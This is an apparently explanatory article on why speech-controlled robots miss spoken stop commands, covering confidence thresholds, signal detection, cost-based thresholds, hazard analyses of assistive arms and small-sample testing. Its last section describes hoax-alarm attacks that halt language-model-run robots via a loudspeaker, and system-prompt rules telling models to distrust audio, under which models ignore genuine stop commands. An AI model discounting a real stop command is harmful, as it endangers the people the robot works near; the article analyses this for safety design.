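# When a robot takes a stop command for noise: missed stops, confidence thresholds and safe design

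## How a confidence threshold turns a stop command into noise

Robots that work near people need a way for those people to halt them. The oldest is a red button. Many newer machines also respond to a spoken word, a raised hand, a radio message or the extended stop arm of a school bus. A stop command is any such signal, from a person or a sign, for a robot to halt.

A stop button opens or closes an electrical contact, so there is little to interpret. A spoken "stop" reaches the robot mixed with motor whine, music and other people's talk, and software has to separate the word from the rest. The software usually computes a confidence score, a number for how strongly the input resembles the command, and compares it with a fixed threshold. The robot stops if the score is above the threshold and otherwise carries on, as it would after any other noise. A missed stop is a real command on which the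 robot does not act, and a false stop is a stop that nobody commanded and nothing required. Raising the threshold reduces false stops but increases missed ones. Real commands score lower in loud or confused surroundings, so the robot misses more of them where people are most likely to need them.

A spoken "stop" is seldom an emergency stop in the strict sense, though developers often call it one. An emergency stop is triggered by a person, by hand, to avert harm, through a dedicated device that overrides all other functions. A protective stop is made by the robot's safety system to protect people, and work can then resume in an orderly way. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes both in MammoBot, a two-armed prototype from the University of York that supports patients with little upper-body strength during breast X-rays.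 When a patient or radiographer says "stop", MammoBot makes a protective stop: the arms cease to move, the sensing stays on, and an operator supervises the recovery. Separate hardware emergency stops disable the motors at once, whereas a spoken "stop" has to pass through a good deal of software first.

### From microphone to motor

Suppose someone says "stop" to a moving robot arm. A microphone turns the sound into a stream of numbers, and software may reduce the noise in it. A speech detector then marks the stretches that seem to contain a voice, and often discards the rest. A recogniser converts what remains into text, or into a score for each word on a short list, and a rule compares the score with the threshold. A command that passes goes either to a planner, the software that chooses the robot's next action, or straight to the motor controller. The controller brakes the joints and cuts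 their power. Safety standards define several categories of stop, which differ in the order of these steps.

Oh, Jung and Kim (2025), in *Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN*, describe one such chain for an industrial arm that assembles a puzzle cube. A speech detector filters out sound below −40 decibels, and the remaining audio goes in one-second pieces over a network to Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. The arm accepts a command only if the confidence exceeds 0.9 and the text is within two character edits of the expected word. "Meomchwo", Korean for "stop", must pass the same test as "sijakhae", "start", although missing a stop command can do far more harm. They report that the arm recognised every spoken stop and took 1.2 seconds on average to respond, including braking. A gripper moving at 25 centimetres a second could travel nearly 30 centimetres in that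 time. For spoken commands in general, accuracy was 94% in ordinary factory noise, 87% in louder noise, and 78% with the local recogniser that takes over when the network fails. The arm also has a physical button that cuts the power.

Noise reduction can damage the word it is meant to make clearer. Saladukha, Koriabkin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multichannel Keyword Spotting for Noisy Conditions* that two standard techniques, combining several microphones to favour one direction and subtracting an estimate of the noise, may distort or suppress the useful signal. *Lend me an Ear* (2026), on speech in factories, adds that enhancement algorithms perform worse in strong background noise.

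*Normalise or condition?* (Lin, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a recogniser for ten spoken flight commands, including "stop", that runs on a drone beside its own rotors. Several versions estimate the rotor noise from the two seconds before each decision. When the throttle changed just before a command, those versions lost 9 to 16 percentage points of accuracy until the estimate adjusted to the new noise. A sudden change in rotor speed is also when someone on the ground might well shout "stop".

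### Never detected, scored too low, or discounted

A stop command can fail to reach the brakes in three ways, and each needs a different fix. The speech detector may discard the sound before it reaches the recogniser. The recogniser may score the sound below the threshold. Or the recogniser may identify the word correctly, but the planner may treat it as unimportant.

The best measurements of commands that software never detects come from dictation. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) tested the speech recognizer Whisper on whispered English messages, with and without a small speech detector called Silero that first dropped whatever it classed as silence. Adding Silero raised the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words in the correct text, from 10.1% to 51.4%, mostly because of missing words. Silero had classed only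 37% of the whispered slices of audio as speech. Those messages came from one speaker, but the rate also rose in recordings of 107 others, from 11.5% to 38.3%.

Dictating an email is different from telling a robot to stop, and whispering is an extreme case, but a person who is winded, hoarse or weak may manage little more than a whisper. With ordinary speech in a quiet room, Silero made almost no difference (8.3% without dropping, 8.0% with it), so a developer who tested the system in a normal voice would see no sign of the problem.

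Lowering the detector's threshold largely fails to fix the problem here. With Silero set to 0.2, Mansoor and colleagues still measured a 41.1% error rate on whispers. Replacing Silero with another detector, TEN, reduced the rate to 10.7%, close to the rate when all audio is sent to the recogniser. Changing the recogniser's own threshold doesn't help either, because the recogniser never scores a sound that the detector has discarded. Those sounds are therefore also missing from any log of scores.

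Developers put a detector there because Whisper sometimes produces words from audio that contains no speech, so a robot that acted on raw transcripts would sometimes act on words nobody had said. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) puts the rate of these false transcripts at about 47% across three collections of everyday sounds, with Whisper's built-in no-speech threshold at its default of 0.6. The best alternative setting in the same test lowered the rate only to 46%. The original Whisper paper, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), paired the 0.6 threshold with a second test, on the average probability of the words produced, because the two were more reliable together.

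Discounting a stop command happens later in the chain, for example when a developer who fears hoax alarms instructs the language model running a robot to treat all audio as unreliable. Steinberg and Gal (2026) tested this defence, among others, in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*. A planner with other priorities can also discount the command without such an instruction.

Some designers therefore route the stop command around the planner. In Xiao and Cossovich's *VoiceGuard* (2026), a voice interface for a wheelchair-mounted arm, a detector on a local computer listens for "stop" at all times and signals the arm controller directly, bypassing the language model that interprets other requests. It halted the arm on 20 of 20 attempts, with a median delay of 210 milliseconds. This is encouraging, but a detector that misses one command in eight would still detect all 20 about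 7% of the time. The test was also limited to commands given by lab members at a fixed tray.

A bypass of this kind removes only the risk that the system will discount a stop command after transcribing it. In *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots*, Sangchai, Boonpun and colleagues (2025) describe an arm that halts on the word "STOP", before any reasoning, and stays halted until the user says "OKAY". The system still depends on a transcription service, AssemblyAI, to recognise the word. When Mansoor and colleagues tested two AssemblyAI models in late 2026, both left out more than a quarter of whispered words.

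### Two overlapping curves

A stop command that scores below the confidence threshold is, in theory, the most common kind of missed stop and the easiest to analyse. It can be analysed with signal detection theory, which radar engineers and psychologists developed in the middle of the twentieth century. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) applies the theory to yes-or-no judgements in fields from health care to the military. In all of these judgements, the evidence varies, the two possible causes produce overlapping evidence, and somebody has to set a threshold for answering yes.

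In a simple model, a robot cuts its audio into one-second windows and gives each one a score. The scores of windows that hold only noise follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a spread (standard deviation) of 1. The scores of windows that hold a real "stop" follow a bell curve with the same spread, centred on 3. The centres are therefore 3 standard deviations apart. This distance, called d′ ("d-prime"), is a standard measure of how well a detector can tell signal from noise.

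With the threshold at 2.5, a noise window causes a false stop only if it lands at least two and a half spreads above its centre, which happens in 0.6% of windows. The robot takes a real command for noise, causing a missed stop, if the command lands more than half a spread below its own centre, which happens 31% of the time.

When somebody switches on a vacuum cleaner, the word is harder to make out and the centre of the second curve drops to 2. The threshold hasn't changed, but it is now half a spread above the typical command's score, so the robot misses 69% of commands. To get back to 31%, an engineer would have to lower the threshold to 1.5. Then 6.7% of noise windows would cause a false stop, about eleven times as many as before.

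*Better Decisions through Science*, a popular article by Swets, Dawes and Monahan, distinguishes two ways an engineer can address this. One is to increase accuracy, which in the example means moving the curves apart with a better microphone or recogniser. The other leaves accuracy unchanged and sets the threshold where the decision is most useful, given that catching more true cases also produces more false alarms.

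The drone experiment is a close real counterpart. Lin and colleagues mixed recorded command words with rotor noise from an aircraft the recogniser had never encountered, and set the threshold so that rotor noise alone caused one false alarm an hour. The better versions of the recogniser caught about 84% to 86% of commands when speech and noise were equally strong (0 decibels), and 52% to 61% when the noise was ten times as powerful as the speech (−10 decibels). These figures cover all ten commands together. The recorded words lacked the raised voice that people use beside a loud machine, but real conditions can also be far worse than those in the test. In the drone recordings that supplied the noise, human sounds were 2.5 to 57 decibels weaker than the noise around them.

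The worked example is too optimistic because it moves only the curve for commands, whereas a new environment can also shift the curve for noise. Lin and colleagues trained one version on clean speech only, and it recognised 98% of clean words. Beside the rotors, at 0 decibels, it recognised only 61% and mistook every noise-only clip for a command. Most of the versions trained only on rotor noise gave about one false alarm an hour on that noise, but the rate for these versions rose to 25 to 50 an hour when alarms, knocks, footsteps or traffic were added. A threshold's success in one room is therefore weak evidence that it will work in another.

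### The price of each mistake

The right confidence threshold depends on how bad each mistake would be. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general principle that the best option is the one with the lowest expected cost, given the probability that each possibility is true.

For a stop command there are two options. Let *p* be the probability that the command is real, C_false the cost of a false stop and C_missed the cost of a missed one, and let correct decisions cost nothing. If the robot stops, it pays C_false only when the command was not real, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_false. If it carries on, it pays C_missed only when the command was real, so the expected cost is *p* × C_missed. Stopping is cheaper when

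*p* × C_missed > (1 − *p*) × C_false,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_missed).

Under this rule, any threshold implies how bad a false stop is compared with a missed one. A threshold of 0.5 treats the two mistakes as equally bad. A threshold of 0.8 is right only if C_false is four times C_missed, meaning a needless pause is four times as bad as ignoring a stop command. At 0.9 the ratio is nine to one. It is hard to imagine anyone defending such a ratio for a robot arm near a person's body. Suppose instead that C_false is 10, for a spilled drink and some lost time, and C_missed is 1,000, for an injury. The threshold is then 10/1,010, or about 1%, so the robot should halt even when it is 98% likely that nobody told it to.

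The rule applies only to probabilities, and a confidence score may not be one. In a well-calibrated recogniser, eight in ten of the signals scored 0.8 are real. The clean-speech model on the drone found a command in every stretch of rotor noise, so it was badly miscalibrated there, however well calibrated it had been in a quiet room.

Calibration can also fail because commands are far more common in the training data than in real use. Lin and colleagues trained their recogniser on twelve roughly equal classes, so about one clip in twelve was a "stop". In flight there might be one an hour, or one in 3,600 one-second windows. If a score of 0.7, their default threshold, meant a 70% probability of "stop" on the training clips, the evidence behind that score would have to be about 26 times as likely to occur with a "stop" as without one. When only one window in 3,600 holds the command, the same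 evidence gives a probability of about 0.7%.

A high threshold is therefore not necessarily too strict. A raw score of 0.7 is easy to mistake for a probability of 70%, but in use it might correspond to a probability not far from the 1% given by the cost rule, or it might not. Lin and colleagues chose their operating points by counting false alarms, as most engineers do, and Oh and colleagues don't relate their threshold of 0.9 to any cost.

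### Rare commands and false stops by the hour

The arguments so far favour a low threshold, but stop commands are rare, which favours a higher one. A robot may listen all day for a word that somebody says twice a week, and it could make a false stop at any moment of silence, chatter or clatter. If noise sets off the detector in only 0.1% of one-second windows, the robot makes 3.6 false stops an hour, or about 29 in an eight-hour shift.

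In the worked example, the effect on missed stops is severe:

| Threshold | False stops per hour | Commands missed, quiet room (centre 3) | Commands missed, loud room (centre 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 240 | 7% | 31% |
| 2.5 | 22 | 31% | 69% |
| 3.09 | 3.6 | 54% | 86% |
| 3.45 | 1 | 67% | 93% |

Limiting this detector to one false stop an hour means missing two in three stop commands in a quiet room and nearly all of them in a loud one. Some designers add a persistence filter, which makes the robot wait until a signal has lasted or recurred before it acts. Lin and colleagues, for instance, require two successive scores above the threshold, a tenth of a second apart.

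False stops are a safety problem because people switch off machines that halt for no reason, or find ways around them. Noise can also trigger commands that start motion. In *Why Does Speech Recognition Pickup Background Noise*, a thread on the forum of the hobby-robot company Synthiam, a user complains that stray noises set the robot moving and sometimes break it. The company's support chatbot recommends raising the confidence for the wake word (the word that opens the microphone to commands) from 0.75 to 0.80 or 0.85, avoiding very short words such as "stop", and switching off listening as soon as a command has come through. This advice is sensible for commands that start motion but dangerous for a stop command, because a robot that stops listening once it begins to move will miss every "stop" spoken during the movement.

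Consumer products balance false activations against misses according to what users will tolerate. The documentation of openWakeWord, the open-source detector library on which VoiceGuard runs, suggests a default threshold of 0.5 and aims for fewer than one false activation every two hours and fewer than 5% misses. It describes these levels as below the average user's "annoyance threshold". Annoyance is a fair measure for a kitchen speaker, but it has no obvious connection with the harm a robot arm could do if it kept moving after a missed stop command.

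According to the same documentation, if one attempt in 20 fails, an attempt and its retry will both fail only once in 400. This assumes that the two failures are unrelated. In steady noise they are closely related, because the noise that hid the first "stop" is still there for the second. A person in the path of a robot may also not have time to repeat the command. The library can optionally use Silero as an extra check, so that a detection counts only if Silero finds speech at the same moment. This reduces false activations from bangs and hums, but given what Silero did to whispers in the dictation tests, it could also reject commands from people with weak voices. Without this check, the library's models recognise those voices reasonably well, according to its documentation.

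Requiring a wake word before "stop" also makes missed stops more likely. Lin and colleagues recommend a wake word for their drone because bystanders' speech set off every version more than 50 times an hour, and some versions more than 100 times, though some of that speech did contain command words. But the drone then has to recognize two words. If each has a 60% chance of being recognized at −10 decibels, and the chances are independent, both are recognized only 36% of the time. VoiceGuard avoids this problem by requiring its wake phrase for requests but not for stop commands.

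Rarity also makes testing difficult. The developer of *hey-claude*, a wake-word model built for openWakeWord, found that a version that passed a 30-second silence test produced 90 false activations an hour in a 120-second test. At that rate, a 30-second test would record no false activations almost half the time. To be reasonably sure that a detector makes fewer than one false stop an hour, a tester needs about three hours of representative sound with no false stops. Missed stops need a separate test with many real commands in bad conditions, because a silence test of any length can't measure them.

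One calculation can account for both how rare commands are and how serious each error is. In the quiet room, one window in every 10,000 contains a real "stop" (about one every three hours). Suppose a false stop carries a penalty of 10 and a missed stop 1,000. Under the rule, the robot stops when the probability of a command reaches 1%, and because commands are so rare, that happens only when a window's score passes 3.04. At that threshold the robot makes about four false stops an hour and misses half of all commands, yet no other threshold gives this detector a lower total penalty. If the penalty for a missed stop is 10,000, the threshold drops to 2.27 and the robot misses 23% of commands. If the penalty stays at 1,000 but the arm is approaching someone's face, where one window in 100 might contain a command, the threshold drops to 1.5 and the robot misses 7%. The recogniser and the sound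 of the word are the same in all three cases.

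## A spoken "stop" to an assistive robot arm

Assistive robot arms work within touching distance of people who often cannot push them away, step back or reach a button. For some, speech may be the only way to give a stop command. MammoBot, the York prototype for breast X-rays, supports a patient under both arms, and radiographers cannot take over by hand during an exposure because of the radiation. A patient would typically use the robot once every three years, so she would have no practice in giving it commands.

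### Two hazards and one threshold

Stefanakos and colleagues looked for hazards in the MammoBot procedure at the design stage. They drew a diagram of the procedure with help from radiographers, roboticists and a spinal-injuries charity, and applied two hazard analysis methods to it.

In SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), analysts go through the diagram step by step and use five guide words to consider how each step could go wrong. "Omission" means that the robot fails to do something it should, and "commission" that it does something it shouldn't. "Early" and "late" cover bad timing, and "value" covers wrong content, such as too much force. For each deviation, the analysts record the causes, the effects, any existing protection and a recommended change. Stefanakos and colleagues also gave each deviation a hazard level. High means a credible path to harming the patient,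 Medium a condition that could become unsafe if nobody dealt with it, and Low a contained problem that mainly interrupts the work. Delays and frustration count as Annoyance.

STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, is based on the fact that accidents can happen even when every component works as designed. Analysts model the system as a set of controllers, the things they control and the feedback between them. They then look for control actions that would be unsafe if given, withheld, mistimed or continued for too long. Stefanakos and colleagues applied STPA to radiographers and patients and found 35 unsafe actions. Three of these, all with a High hazard level, concern patients who need the robot to stop but don't say so, or say so too late, because of fear, difficulty communicating or a delay in reporting discomfort. The recommended changes are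 an easy way to stop the robot, a signal that takes little effort, and a stop channel that is always active.

The SHARD table covers the robot's side of the same exchange. At one step in the diagram, the robot checks whether anyone has asked it to stop. Two of the deviations at that step are a missed stop and a false stop:

| | Stop request not recognised (omission) | Stop triggered unintentionally (commission) |
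|---|---|---|
| Possible causes | Speech recognition fails; software misses a screen input; manual control is unavailable | Recogniser reports a "stop" nobody said; someone presses or clicks by accident |
| Effect | Robot keeps moving after the patient or radiographer has asked it to stop | Procedure pauses needlessly; patient may worry |
| Recommendation | Redundant channels (voice, screen, manual control), at least one of them safety-rated and independent of the screen | Robust keyword detection and confidence filtering; guarded or press-and-hold button; explicit confirmation before resuming |
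| Hazard level | High | Low |

A safety-rated channel is one that engineers have designed and assessed to a defined level of reliability. Each recommendation makes sense for its own column, but both columns depend on the same recogniser. Confidence filtering applies a threshold, so a stricter filter reduces the hazard rated Low in the right column but increases the one rated High in the left. "Robust keyword detection", in the same cell, can reduce both. The button involves a similar conflict, because a guard or a press-and-hold action prevents accidental presses but could make the button harder for MammoBot's patients to use. They have little upper-body strength, and the robot will be holding their arms.

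In SHARD, analysts consider one deviation at a time, so they can easily recommend a remedy for one row that makes the next row worse. The revised requirements don't resolve this, because they don't limit the share of spoken stops that the recogniser may miss. They require that nothing bypass a stop request and that it travel through a high-priority channel, but this helps only once the system has recognised the request.

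Going by the hazard levels alone, the threshold should be low, but a false stop is not always trivial. After any interruption, MammoBot must recheck the patient's posture and readiness and its own planned movement before it moves, so she spends longer in an uncomfortable position. If a false stop cut off an X-ray exposure, the radiographer might have to repeat it, and the same table rates a needless repeat as Medium. A higher threshold may be justified during the short exposure, when the arms are holding still anyway, with a low one whenever they move.

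All of this is expert judgement about a modelled procedure. Stefanakos and colleagues tried the arms on a weighted mannequin and a member of the team, but reported no test of the speech recogniser.

### What 20 successful stops prove

In a test, VoiceGuard, the wheelchair-mounted arm with a local stop detector, halted 20 times out of 20. The design also addresses another hazard rated High in the MammoBot table, a stop request processed too slowly. Xiao and Cossovich measured a median delay of 210 milliseconds from the end of the spoken word, so the time it takes to say "stop" is additional.

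To see what 20 successes prove, suppose that the detector misses a fraction *m* of commands and that each trial is independent of the others. The probability of no misses in *n* trials is then (1 − *m*)ⁿ. By convention, a test rules out a miss rate at 95% confidence if a faultless run would have less than a 5% chance of happening at that rate. For 20 trials the limit is

(1 − *m*)²⁰ = 0.05, which gives *m* ≈ 0.14.

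So the trials show only that the miss rate is probably below about 14%. At 14%, someone who said "stop" to the arm twice a week would find it still moving about 14 times a year.

Supporting a claim of one miss in 1,000 takes far more evidence. Setting *m* to 0.001 and solving for *n* gives 2,995 trials without a miss. If the detector misses once during the test, the number needed rises to about 4,700. In general, *n* trials without a miss support a miss rate of approximately 3/*n*.

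At one every ten seconds, 3,000 trials would take a little over eight hours, and a loudspeaker could play recorded voices overnight. Variety is harder to get. The formula assumes that the trials resemble real use, and 3,000 commands from one healthy speaker in a quiet laboratory give little evidence of how the detector would perform for anyone else. A detector that fails on a particular voice is likely to fail on it repeatedly. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one user in 20 has such a voice, a tester would need 59 different speakers, chosen at random from the likely users, and the detector would have to work for all of them.

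Xiao and Cossovich don't report any stop trials of VoiceGuard in loud noise or with distressed speakers, and they don't give the detector's threshold or its rate of false stops. Without that rate, a perfect score on real commands is hard to interpret. A detector with its threshold near zero would also halt the arm on 20 of 20 commands, but it would halt the arm when nobody had given a command too. The arm completed 16 of 20 deliveries, and most of the failures were missed grasps, so VoiceGuard's detector clearly wasn't halting it constantly. But 20 deliveries are too few to establish how often it would stop the arm falsely over a day of conversation. Xiao and Cossovich point out that the microphone picks up a caregiver's speech as easily as the user's. This is useful when the caregiver sees a danger, but a nuisance if the arm halts because she mentions a bus stop. They call their tests preliminary,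 and a study with wheelchair users is under ethics review.

The evidence is thinner for the industrial arm that Sangchai and colleagues described in December 2025. In their recognition test, three people each said "Stop" once, and the system recognised all three. By the same formula, the miss rate could still be as high as 63%. In a separate test during motion, they measured an average delay of 1.41 seconds but did not report how many stops they averaged. Cloud transcription may account for much of the delay. A gripper moving at 25 centimetres a second would travel about 35 centimetres in that time, compared with about 5 centimetres during VoiceGuard's 210 milliseconds.

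That arm's restart word, "OKAY", is also a worry because people naturally say it after a fright ("okay, what happened?"). A strict threshold is the safe choice for a word that restarts motion, and a rarer word would be safer still. MammoBot's requirements instead let it restart only after explicit confirmation and a new round of checks.

Tests for false activations can be just as small. *Voice-Interactive Surgical Agent for Multimodal Patient Data Control* (2025) describes a system that lets surgeons call up patient data after the wake word "davinci". In one test, the detector ran for an hour while someone spoke an unrelated command every four minutes. Nothing triggered it, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to three false activations an hour.

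Developers also tend to set one target for all spoken commands. Oh and colleagues, who built the puzzle-assembling arm, aimed for more than 90% recognition accuracy. That target is reasonable for "start", which a user can repeat, but it would allow the arm to miss nearly one "stop" in ten.

### Noise, fear and unfamiliar voices

Speech recognition measurements beyond these small tests give some idea of what the arms would face, and factory noise has been studied the longest. In *The Effect of Different Occupational Background Noises on Voice Recognition Accuracy*, Li, Yerebakan and colleagues (2022) mixed short spoken words, including "stop", with the sounds of pile driving, a concrete mixer, hammering, a weeder and a chainsaw. Recognition was much worse in these noises than in white noise, the steady hiss that developers often use for testing. It fell sharply once the noise passed about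 60 decibels, roughly the level of conversation, and a chainsaw produces about 108 decibels. A recogniser with a noise-reduction stage did 14% to 35% better than a plain one, but the two also differed in design and training, so noise reduction may not explain the whole difference.

Noise seems to do less harm in a more recent test. In *Assessing Traditional and Deep Learning Voice Recognition Models for Reliable Control*, Kolanur, Khyadad and colleagues (2026) trained a recogniser to tell "pick" from "place" for an industrial arm. Its accuracy was 93% when the speech was 100 times as powerful as the noise (20 decibels), 89% at 10 decibels and 84% at 5. But with only two words to choose from, blind guessing would be right half the time, so a recogniser could reach 84% by hearing 68% of the commands and guessing the rest. A stop detector can't benefit from guessing like this, because most of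 the time nobody is speaking. Kolanur and colleagues leave "stop" and "emergency halt" to future work.

All 40 of their voices were also synthetic, which probably made the result better than it would be with human speakers. In a comparison of four synthetic voices with human speech, the surgical agent transcribed the synthetic voices more accurately because their pronunciation was clear and native-like. The human speakers were better at recovering from errors, since they could rephrase a command and stress the important words, but a person who needs an arm to stop at once may not get a second attempt.

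Noise can have little effect on speech recognition when the microphone system is good and the speaker is close. *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* (2026) describes a talking robot built for the 2025 World Expo in Osaka. In a laboratory pilot, one person spoke to it from about a metre away. The share of wrong characters in the transcript was 6.7% in quiet and 7.2% with loud background noise from loudspeakers, and it didn't change when the robot kept turning from side to side. But the pilot tested only one voice, and the speaker had no reason to be frightened.

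Fear and shouting change the voice itself. In *BERSting at the Screams*, Tuttösí, Dhillon and colleagues (2025) asked 98 professional actors to speak, shout and scream short nonsense phrases at home, in seven emotions, with a phone at various distances. Whisper's medium-sized English model got 24% of words wrong in ordinary speech and 40% in shouted speech. Its error rate was 23% for neutral voices and 36% for frightened ones. Four other recognisers also did worse on shouts, two of them by 33 percentage points. Whisper's error rate also rose with distance, from 25% with the phone near the body to 45% with it outside the room.

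These figures are not miss rates for a stop command, because nonsense phrases give a recogniser no context, the emotions were acted, and detecting one word is easier than transcribing any sentence. The direction of the effect is still a concern, because most developers test with calm voices at close range. Whisper's error rate fell to 17% when Tuttösí and colleagues kept only the neutral, unshouted recordings made next to the body.

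A raised voice is also louder, which should help. *Synthesizing the Lombard Effect* (2026), named after people's habit of speaking up in noise, tests artificial speech with adjustable vocal effort. More effort made the speech more audible in every kind of noise, especially restaurant chatter. At the most extreme setting, speech recognition got worse because the voice no longer resembled the speech in the recogniser's training data. The recognition tests also held overall loudness constant, so they left out the main advantage of a real shout. A firm, loud "stop" may therefore be the easiest to recognise in a noisy room, and a scream one of the hardest. Recordings of frightened people shouting "stop" would be a simple addition to a detector's training data.

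Accents get less attention in these tests. Li and colleagues used words spoken by native English speakers. Tuttösí and colleagues included 26 actors with non-native accents but didn't report results for them separately. They do cite earlier research that found strong bias in modern recognisers against regional and non-native accents.

Impaired speech matters more for assistive arms, and the evidence on it is even weaker. Motor neurone disease, cerebral palsy and multiple sclerosis can weaken the limbs and also slur or weaken speech, so the people who most need a spoken stop may have the voices that recognisers handle worst. Neither Xiao and Cossovich nor Sangchai and colleagues report a test with such speakers. The closest measurement is the whispered dictation described earlier, in which a speech detector discarded most of the audio before it reached the recogniser. The STPA table for MammoBot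 lists physical and cognitive limits among the common sources of error and recommends alternative inputs. For someone with a weak voice, that could mean a squeeze bulb or a switch beside the head.

A closer microphone helps with noise. For very loud workplaces, Hollmann and Hägele (2008), in *The use of voice control for industrial robots in noisy manufacturing environments*, proposed a throat microphone. It cancels background noise very well, but its signal is quite unlike an ordinary microphone's, so the recogniser would probably have to be adapted. In the forum thread *Why Does Speech Recognition Pickup Background Noise*, a robot owner reports that after he switched to a noise-cancelling headset, his robot recognised at least 98% of commands with no false triggers, but nobody else could command it any more. On MammoBot, if only the patient wore a headset, the radiographer couldn't give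 commands. An arm that relies on a headset for ordinary requests could keep an open microphone for "stop" alone.

### One setting for every command

According to Synthiam's *How to add the Speech Recognition robot skill*, a single menu in the software this owner uses sets the minimum confidence for all phrases, and the software ignores anything that scores lower. Synthiam's *Speech Recognition Tutorial* gives an example with a score of 0.35. The software displays its best guess, marks it "low confidence" and does nothing, even if the guess is right.

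Users have complained about both missed stops and false ones. In *Found An Interesting Glitch*, a post on the company's forum, the owner of a robot named Gizmo reports that it obeys every spoken command except "stop", which is "a little disconcerting when he is on his way out of the room". The company replied that one-word commands are "a no-no for speech recognition", and that users shouldn't yell or talk quickly. Another user found that background noise triggered "robot stop" when he wasn't speaking. Raising the shared threshold would reduce these false stops but make Gizmo more likely to miss a real one.

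The advice to use longer phrases is sound, because a longer phrase gives the recogniser more evidence. In the worked example from the first section, a detector limited to 3.6 false stops an hour missed 86% of commands in a loud room. With a three-word phrase, the miss rate at the same threshold would fall to about 36% if each word contributed as much independent evidence as the single word did. Real noise often covers neighbouring words together, so the actual gain would be smaller.

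A frightened person is unlikely to say "robot stop moving", the wording that Synthiam's support chatbot suggests. A longer phrase also takes more time to say and is easier to get wrong. *VoiceAlign* (2026), a study of the voice interface Voice Control, found that 26.9% of spoken commands failed. Wrong wording caused 35.8% of those failures, so it made nearly one command in ten fail. The participants were doing correction tasks, with no robot arm moving towards them. A single-word command avoids most of this problem if people say the right word, but some will shout "no", "wait" or "whoa" instead. VoiceGuard accepts "pause" as well as "stop", and a detector could accept several more words, though each would add false stops.

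It makes more sense to keep the short word and give it its own threshold. Synthiam's software already allows this, although its manuals don't suggest it. Owners can write a script that runs whenever the software recognizes a phrase with low confidence. According to the newer manual, *Speech Recognition*, the software also stores the phrase and its score even when it takes no action. A few lines of code could halt the robot whenever the phrase is "stop" and the score is above, say, 0.3, while "open gripper" would still have to reach 0.8. The robot would sometimes pause for no reason, but each pause would delay its owner by only a few seconds.

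## Robots run by language models that are told to distrust their microphones

In some robots, a language model chooses the next action based on a transcript of what the microphone picked up, a camera image and the current task. Such a robot can discount a "stop" even when its software has recognised the word correctly.

In April 2026, Steinberg and Gal, of the University of Haifa, tested defences against hoax alarms on a simulated home robot. Language models tend to act on safety warnings, so anyone with a cheap loudspeaker could halt a robot repeatedly by playing false alarms. A hoax and a real command can produce exactly the same transcript. This limits the obvious defence, which is to make the model more sceptical through its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before anything else.

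### What scepticism costs

At each decision, the model received a computer-generated picture of a room, a task such as fetching a baby's bottle, the conversation so far and a log of overheard speech. It then chose one of 25 actions, including "stop", "alert a human" and "acknowledge". Steinberg and Gal inserted short stop commands and hazard warnings, in English and Chinese, into the log. They tested four models that accept both images and text (Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5-Nano, InternVL3.5-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B) with seven system prompts. These are the results for the five most effective phrases:

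| Instruction in the system prompt | Trials in which the robot halted, average | Range across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary home-assistant prompt | 67.6% | 45–84% |
| Act only on registered voices | 57.8% | 39–94% |
| Check the alarm against the camera image | 30.6% | 10–71% |
| Make no hard stop on audio alone | 24.2% | 8–45% |
| Reason through four checks first | 22.0% | 12–34% |
| Treat all audio as unreliable | 11.7% | 2–30% |
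| Require three consistent signals within five seconds | 9.1% | 0–30% |

Telling the model that audio is unreliable makes it respond to fewer hoaxes, but also to fewer real alarms. Steinberg and Gal report that with this prompt, all four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards, and GPT-5-Nano responded to only 0.6%.

That second finding is less solid than the first. The paper doesn't describe a separate test with genuine hazards, in either the main text or the appendix, and it gives no matching figures for the ordinary prompt. Hazard warnings rarely stopped the robot anyway. Pooled over all models and prompts, individual warnings stopped it between 1.7% and 10.9% of the time, so a response rate below 7% may not be much of a drop.

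The wording of the prompt, given in the appendix, is better evidence. It tells the model not to act on any commands, warnings or safety signals in the audio log. A model that follows this instruction will ignore a real "stop" along with the fake ones, whatever the exact percentage.

The other prompts have drawbacks too. A model that sees only text can't check who spoke, so it couldn't apply the rule about registered voices, and Qwen halted more often with the rule (94%) than without it (84%). Comparing an alarm with the camera image makes sense for a spill on the floor, but less sense for a person in pain or a finger trapped on the far side of a robot arm.

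Requiring three signals is a persistence filter written in English. It produced the fewest halts on average, but InternVL still halted in 30% of trials. A conventional filter counts signals within a set time, whereas a language model has to interpret a written rule. Steinberg and Gal found that behaviour varied unpredictably between models.

Repeating a phrase can even make a robot less likely to stop. In a separate test, Qwen halted in 70% of trials after hearing a phrase once, 46% after hearing it twice and 43% after hearing it three times. Two different phrases raised the rate to 90%. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of the same emergency. That is reasonable, but a frightened person is more likely to repeat one word than to vary the warning.

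When the prompt called audio unreliable, Qwen chose "acknowledge" in 88% of trials, neither halting nor continuing its task. It replied along the lines of "as instructed, I will not act on audio sensor data". Some of this reflected a general tendency, since Qwen also often chose "acknowledge" when there was no alarm. But if someone shouted "stop", Qwen would reply and not order a halt. Whether the robot kept moving during the reply would depend on its motor controller, which the simulation leaves out.

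### The same results as missed stops

Steinberg and Gal count each halt as a success for the attacker. But nothing in the model's input revealed that there was an attacker, so each trial also shows how the robot would treat a real person who said the same words. With all models, prompts and input arrangements pooled, a bare "stop" halted the robot in 10.4% of trials, so it would have missed about nine in ten real commands. A plea to stop from someone who said they were scared halted it in 7.8%.

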